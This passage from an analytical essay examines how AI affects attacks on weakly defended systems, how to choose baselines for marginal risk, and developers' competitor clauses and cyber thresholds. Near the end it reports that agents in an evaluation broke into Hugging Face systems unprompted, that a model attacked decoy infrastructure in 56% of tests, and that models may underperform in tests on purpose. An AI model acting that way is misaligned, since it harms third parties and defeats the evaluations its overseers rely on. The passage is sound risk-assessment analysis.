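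A 54% rise is still large, and it compares the first ten and a half months of 2026 with all of 2025. If VulnCheck keeps adding flaws at the same average rate, the 2026 total will be about 1,570, or 78% more than in 2025. The increase in 2025 was only 15%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026).

VulnCheck added 495 flaws in the first half of the year, or 2.7 a day, which leaves 868 of this year's additions for the following four and a half months, or 6.4 a day. Garrity concluded from the first-half data that AI's effect had been "real but modest". If VulnCheck calculated both totals in the same way, that conclusion needs to be re-examined.

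The timing fits the arrival of ARTEX and stronger models, but it doesn't prove that they caused the increase. Attackers also had many more published flaws to choose from, and security companies may have become better at spotting attacks. AI may also have contributed indirectly by helping people find those flaws. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the growth in recorded flaws to people, many of them defenders, searching with AI.

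The exploited share is a poor measure of danger. Zero Day Clock, a site that counts both published and exploited flaws, does not divide one count by the other, partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the number of recorded flaws without changing the likelihood of attack. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) likewise attributes the surge partly to changes in reporting. The exploited flaws also include older ones, so they aren't simply a sample of those published in the same year.

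Neither count measures the number of victims. A flaw adds one to VulnCheck's total whether attackers use it against one organisation or 100,000, and attacks on decoys can also count as evidence of exploitation. The FortiGate attacker entered more than 600 devices without exploiting any flaw in them, so those break-ins would add nothing to the total. One more exploitable flaw may make no difference on a long-neglected server. The totals are therefore good evidence that attackers are using a wider range of flaws, but weak evidence of how many more people they are harming.

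### Causes of breaches and the use of AI by criminals

Reviews of actual breaches count victims, and they tend to attribute the breaches more to basic failings than to AI. According to an article reposted on longform.social, the security company Palo Alto Networks examined 750 incidents and emphasised weak authentication, poor monitoring and badly configured systems.

A review of how attackers got in doesn't show whether AI increased the number of break-ins. The FortiGate campaign would appear in such a review as a case of weak authentication, even if the attacker would not have reached so many organisations without AI. Measuring AI's contribution would require knowing how many of those organisations attackers would otherwise have left alone.

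It is also unclear how common AI-assisted attacks are. In an assessment available by April 2026, Microsoft said it had not yet seen attackers use the more adaptive kinds of AI at scale, and that unreliability and operational risk were holding them back. The ARTEX campaigns later that year suggest that this was changing quickly. But the count of 1,600 exposed control panels doesn't measure the number of criminals, and security companies mainly see attacks on their own customers and incidents serious enough to attract attention.

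Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell related products. CrowdStrike and Microsoft sell protection against the attacks they describe, and Anthropic sells the models and promises better safeguards. But commercial interests don't always favour alarming conclusions. VulnCheck, which has played down AI's effect, sells data that helps customers focus on the small share of flaws that attackers exploit. The FBI has no such product, but its knowledge of ARTEX also depends on which victims and companies report attacks.

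## Compared with what? Choosing the baseline

A claim that a model adds little risk has a definite meaning only relative to a baseline, the situation without the model. In the objection from existing tools, the baseline is free tools and the people who run them. Developers deciding whether to release a model often use other baselines, such as the AI models attackers can already get or their own previous model. The same test result can lead to opposite conclusions depending on the baseline.

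Suppose that novices attack 100 copies of one soft target, a small firm's server with several old flaws. With a new model they break into 70 copies, at a cost of $7 per break-in. Three baselines might give these invented results:

| Baseline | Break-ins | Cost per break-in | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made tools without AI | 40 | $100 | 30 break-ins, at 93% lower cost |
| Best AI model already public | 68 | $8 | 2 break-ins, at 13% lower cost |
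| The developer's previous model | 50 | $20 | 20 break-ins, at 65% lower cost |

An evaluator who uses ready-made tools as the baseline would correctly conclude that the model gives novices a lot of uplift, while one who uses the best public model would correctly find almost none. The choice of baseline would matter much less for a camera that still has its factory password, because a free tool, an old model and a new model would all get in cheaply almost every time.

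A comparison with the developer's previous model depends partly on how good that model was. A company that merely catches up with its competitors can appear to add a lot of risk, while one that releases small improvements every few weeks never appears to add much.

AISI's results on Zero Energy show how the choice of baseline changes the measured uplift. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on every attempt, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, the newer model's success rate is no higher, although its median cost is about 61% lower. On The Last Ones, an easier range, even the gain over GPT-5.6 Sol would probably be small, since that model could already almost complete the attack.

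### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) divides baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they do not consistently specify which type they use.

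The "pre-AI" label is loose. The paper's example is a world with only 2023-level technology, which would include GPT-4, the model in Fang and colleagues' test. OpenAI compares its models with an older baseline, such as the tools available in 2021.

A fixed date is a poor baseline for soft targets. Nobody in 2021 had an exploit for a flaw published in 2026, so any model that could use the flaw would seem to offer something new, even if Metasploit already had a free exploit for it. A more sensible baseline is today's ready-made tools, used without AI. This baseline is becoming hard to define too, because people now write some public exploit code with AI.

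A different difficulty with a post-AI baseline is deciding what attackers can actually get from a public model. GPT-6 Astra became widely available in September 2026 with stronger protections against misuse, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A more capable model can give criminals less help than a weaker one, at least until they find a reliable way around its safeguards.

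For attacks on weakly defended systems, the post-AI baseline probably depends more on cheap models with few safeguards, like those most users of the ARTEX attack kit chose, than on the strongest models.

The 2025 paper's main worry is that a shift to post-AI baselines could make each model look safe beside the last while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Suppose that five releases each raise expected harm by 10%:

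1.10⁵ ≈ 1.61

Together the five releases raise it by 61%. A developer that accepts increases of up to 15% would approve all five if it compared each release with the one before. If it compared each with the starting point, it would stop at the second, which brings the total increase to 21%. Ten releases that each add about 4.9% would also reach 61%, so limiting the increase per release achieves little unless the developer also limits how often it releases.

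The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this problem "risk creep". The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum also sees problems with a fixed baseline, because threats evolve for reasons unrelated to AI and a company that kept to an old standard could fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards.

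On soft targets, success rates can't keep compounding, because many are already near their limit. But costs can keep falling, and small reductions can have a sudden effect. In the earlier break-even example, an attack on a small firm brought in $20 on average and cost $150 when a person did the work. If each new model cuts the cost by 30%, it falls as follows:

$150 → $105 → $74 → $51 → $36 → $25 → $18

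The first five models lead to no attacks, because an attack still costs more than it brings in. The sixth makes all 100,000 firms worth attacking and leads to 20,000 break-ins. Someone who compared each model with the previous one would attribute all the harm to the sixth, although it reduced the cost of an attack by the same percentage as each of the others and by fewer dollars. A developer that looked only at harm so far would have had no warning from the first five.

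### When a competitor has released a similar model

Some companies' policies use a post-AI baseline to decide how strong their safeguards must be. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Such a policy could let a company relax its safeguards after a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones.

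OpenAI's clause allows the company to relax its safeguards only if it confirms that the other developer has released such a model and judges that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allows the recommended security for a model to change if the model's abilities don't differ meaningfully from those of less secure public models. Microsoft considers a model's uplift over available tools, including open-weight models.

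In 2025, Anthropic's policy had a competitor clause, justified on the grounds that the company's own contribution to the risk would be small in such a case. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy had committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level.

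The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* no longer contains the 2025 clause, but Anthropic also no longer commits to reducing its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

Anthropic now attaches conditions to arguments from marginal risk. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute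 risk, even if their marginal contribution is limited. Acknowledging this would make risk creep easier to see but would not stop it.

The case for competitor clauses is fairly strong for weakly defended systems. If criminals can download a model that breaks into neglected servers, a closed model that refuses to help them may protect few of those servers. Its refusals can also block security staff who want to test their own systems. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate defensive work.

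Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can apply this reasoning reliably. A company would have to measure another developer's model accurately and know about safeguards that the developer may keep secret. Companies struggle to do either even for their own models. Competitive pressure could also bias their judgement.

They add that relaxing safeguards leaves misuse risk unchanged only if attackers know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using two models together. Recorded attacks on weak systems allow a rough check of these conditions:

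| Condition | Evidence from recorded attacks | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers know about the riskier model | Most ARTEX users chose models with no visible safeguards when the user described the work as a security test | Often |
| Switching is easy | ARTEX lets its user choose the model | Often |
| A second model adds nothing | The FortiGate attacker used one service to write tools and another when stuck | Probably not |

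The first two conditions are less likely to hold for beginners. Someone who has never heard of ARTEX may try a famous chatbot first and give up if it refuses. Safeguards on well-known models could therefore still prevent some attacks by unskilled people, who are the focus of the objection from existing tools.

Williams and colleagues also warn that one careless company could trigger a rapid decline in standards across the industry. Under a principle in European transport regulation, a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. This comparison stops safety from getting worse, whereas a competitor clause gives companies a reason to lower their standards.

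### Should marginal risk decide anything?

The Frontier Model Forum considers frontier safety frameworks most valuable when a model is more than a "similarly effective alternative to existing tools". Its other criteria are that the harm would be severe and large-scale, that it could credibly happen, and that its effects would be very fast or hard to reverse.

Using existing tools as the baseline is reasonable for the easiest soft targets. If a free tool can log in to a camera with its factory password, changing the password will protect the camera, but restricting an AI model won't. Still, "similarly effective" has to include cost and scale, as OpenAI's "net new" condition does.

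Like OpenAI's measure of severe harm, the Forum's would exclude many attacks on weakly defended systems. The Forum gives tens of billions of dollars as an indication of large-scale economic damage. At $10,000 per victim, $20 billion in damage would take 2 million break-ins. The Forum's members have an interest in keeping these frameworks narrow, though the exclusion makes some sense because ordinary security rules already cover many smaller harms.

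Some people entirely reject marginal risk as a basis for decisions. They argue that other people's recklessness doesn't excuse one's own when lives are at stake, and that developers should agree not to build systems whose total risk is unacceptable. If each developer considers only its own contribution to the risk, all of them may build such systems.

Suppose that three companies each offer a model without safeguards, and that any one of the models is enough for criminals to break into the same 20,000 weakly defended servers. Withdrawing all three models would prevent 20,000 break-ins, but withdrawing only one would prevent none, so each company could truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero.

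Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in law. A worker becomes ill after working at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two would have been enough. Each owner could argue that precautions at its own mine would have made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable.

The marginal comparison is still useful to a company deciding whether to spend money on safeguards. In the example, it correctly predicts that one company acting alone would prevent no break-ins. But it is the wrong comparison for a government deciding on a rule for all three companies.

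A sensible baseline includes only what the decision-maker cannot change. For a company acting alone, that includes most of what its competitors have released. For a government or a group of developers, it includes free attack tools and open-weight models that people have already downloaded, but not the models those developers are about to release. This criticism applies less to the objection from existing tools than to competitor clauses, because nobody can recall every copy of Metasploit, while a few companies could agree on safeguards.

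### How developers word their cyber thresholds

Developers' policies also differ in whether they set limits on what a model can do or on how much it helps an attacker:

| Policy | Cyber threshold | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably hardened targets | Uplift, shown through absolute capability |
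| OpenAI, Critical | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, without human guidance | Absolute capability |
| Amazon, February 2025 | The model gives material uplift beyond public research or existing tools | Uplift |
| Meta, February 2025 | The model uniquely enables a catastrophic scenario | Uplift |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None in the policy's main table | Not applicable |

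OpenAI's High level mixes marginal uplift with absolute capability. The word "existing" implies a comparison with what limits attackers now, but the examples describe what the model can do. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons is more explicit about its baseline, measuring help to novices relative to the tools available in 2021. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, refers to uplift in its second cyber tier and absolute capability in its third.

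In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company was still using the framework's levels in November, when it rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported. The model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, had been rated High.

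Meta's test has the strictest causal requirement. A model reaches its critical risk threshold only if the threat scenario would not happen without that particular model. None of the three companies' models in the earlier example would meet this condition, because criminals could use either of the other two.

The main table in Anthropic's policy covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, but it has no cyber threshold. The company may still have safeguards against hacking, because the policy is about the most severe risks, such as threats to humanity's existence, and Anthropic uses separate documents for legal requirements that go further.

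Attacks on weakly defended systems fit none of these thresholds well. A model could automate such attacks on millions of systems without reaching OpenAI's Critical level, which concerns hardened targets. It could reach the High level by removing a bottleneck to larger campaigns, but a test on one undefended machine would not show this. An uplift threshold could cover the model if the company counts lower cost and larger scale as uplift.

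### When absolute capability is the right measure

Tests of absolute capability are much faster than trials with people, so they are useful as an early warning. RAND's trial took months, and an agent surpassed its chatbot results soon afterwards. By contrast, OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached the Critical level the day after its staff decided they could not rule it out. It paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It confirmed the rating 25 days later and released Astra two days after that. A trial as long as RAND's would not have finished before the release.

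OpenAI based the rating partly on tests of exploit writing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws in Google's V8 engine that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unreported flaws. These results are little help in comparing Astra with what attackers could already do, but waiting for that comparison would have delayed the security measures.

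Such abilities can also affect weakly defended systems. CNA reported that GPT-6 Cyber helped develop exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Once fixes for these flaws are public, owners who are slow to install them will be at greater risk.

Tests of absolute capability can also help rule out a risk when a model fails them. If a model can't break into an undefended network despite good tools and plenty of attempts, it is very unlikely to take over a well-defended one by itself. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI notes that some tests can help show that a model has not reached a threshold, but passing them doesn't prove that it has.

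A model's failure on a test is convincing evidence that it lacks an ability only if the evaluators tried hard enough to elicit that ability. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a minimum estimate of a model's ability, since users may later find better ways to direct it. OpenAI also lists models deliberately underperforming in tests as a possible problem.

A few failed attempts are especially weak evidence that a model poses little risk to weakly defended systems. If a model fails all 10 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Even a 1% success rate would produce 1,000 break-ins if attackers used the model against 100,000 systems. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 consecutive failures. A model that fails to complete a whole attack could also still provide uplift on a single step.

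Comparisons with unskilled people are least useful when an AI system attacks without being asked. In 2026, OpenAI agents running the ExploitGym evaluation broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody asked the agents to do this, whereas a tool such as Metasploit needs a person to choose its target. A teenager with free tools might have been able to break into the same systems, but that would not make the agents' attack any less harmful or likely.

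The right baseline for such an attack is what would have happened if the company had not run the agents, or had run them under tighter control. The expected number of these attacks is roughly:

unauthorised break-ins = agent runs × chance of an unauthorised attack per run × chance that the attack succeeds

Suppose a company's agents carry out a billion tasks a year and attack something without permission once in every 10 million tasks, or 100 times a year. If they succeed against soft targets 90% of the time, there will be 90 break-ins, compared with 10 if they succeed 10% of the time. The number of break-ins depends directly on the agents' absolute capability, and there is no reason to subtract what human attackers could have done.

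The chance that an agent attacks at all needs a separate test. OpenAI set up decoy targets to see whether models would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing a difficult assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but a finite set of tests can't rule out behaviour that occurs once in 10 million tasks.

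A competitor's carelessness is also a much weaker excuse for unauthorised attacks by a company's own agents than for misuse. Criminals who already have one capable model may gain little from another, but if a second company's agents carried out as many tasks with the same faults, the expected number of unauthorised attacks would double.
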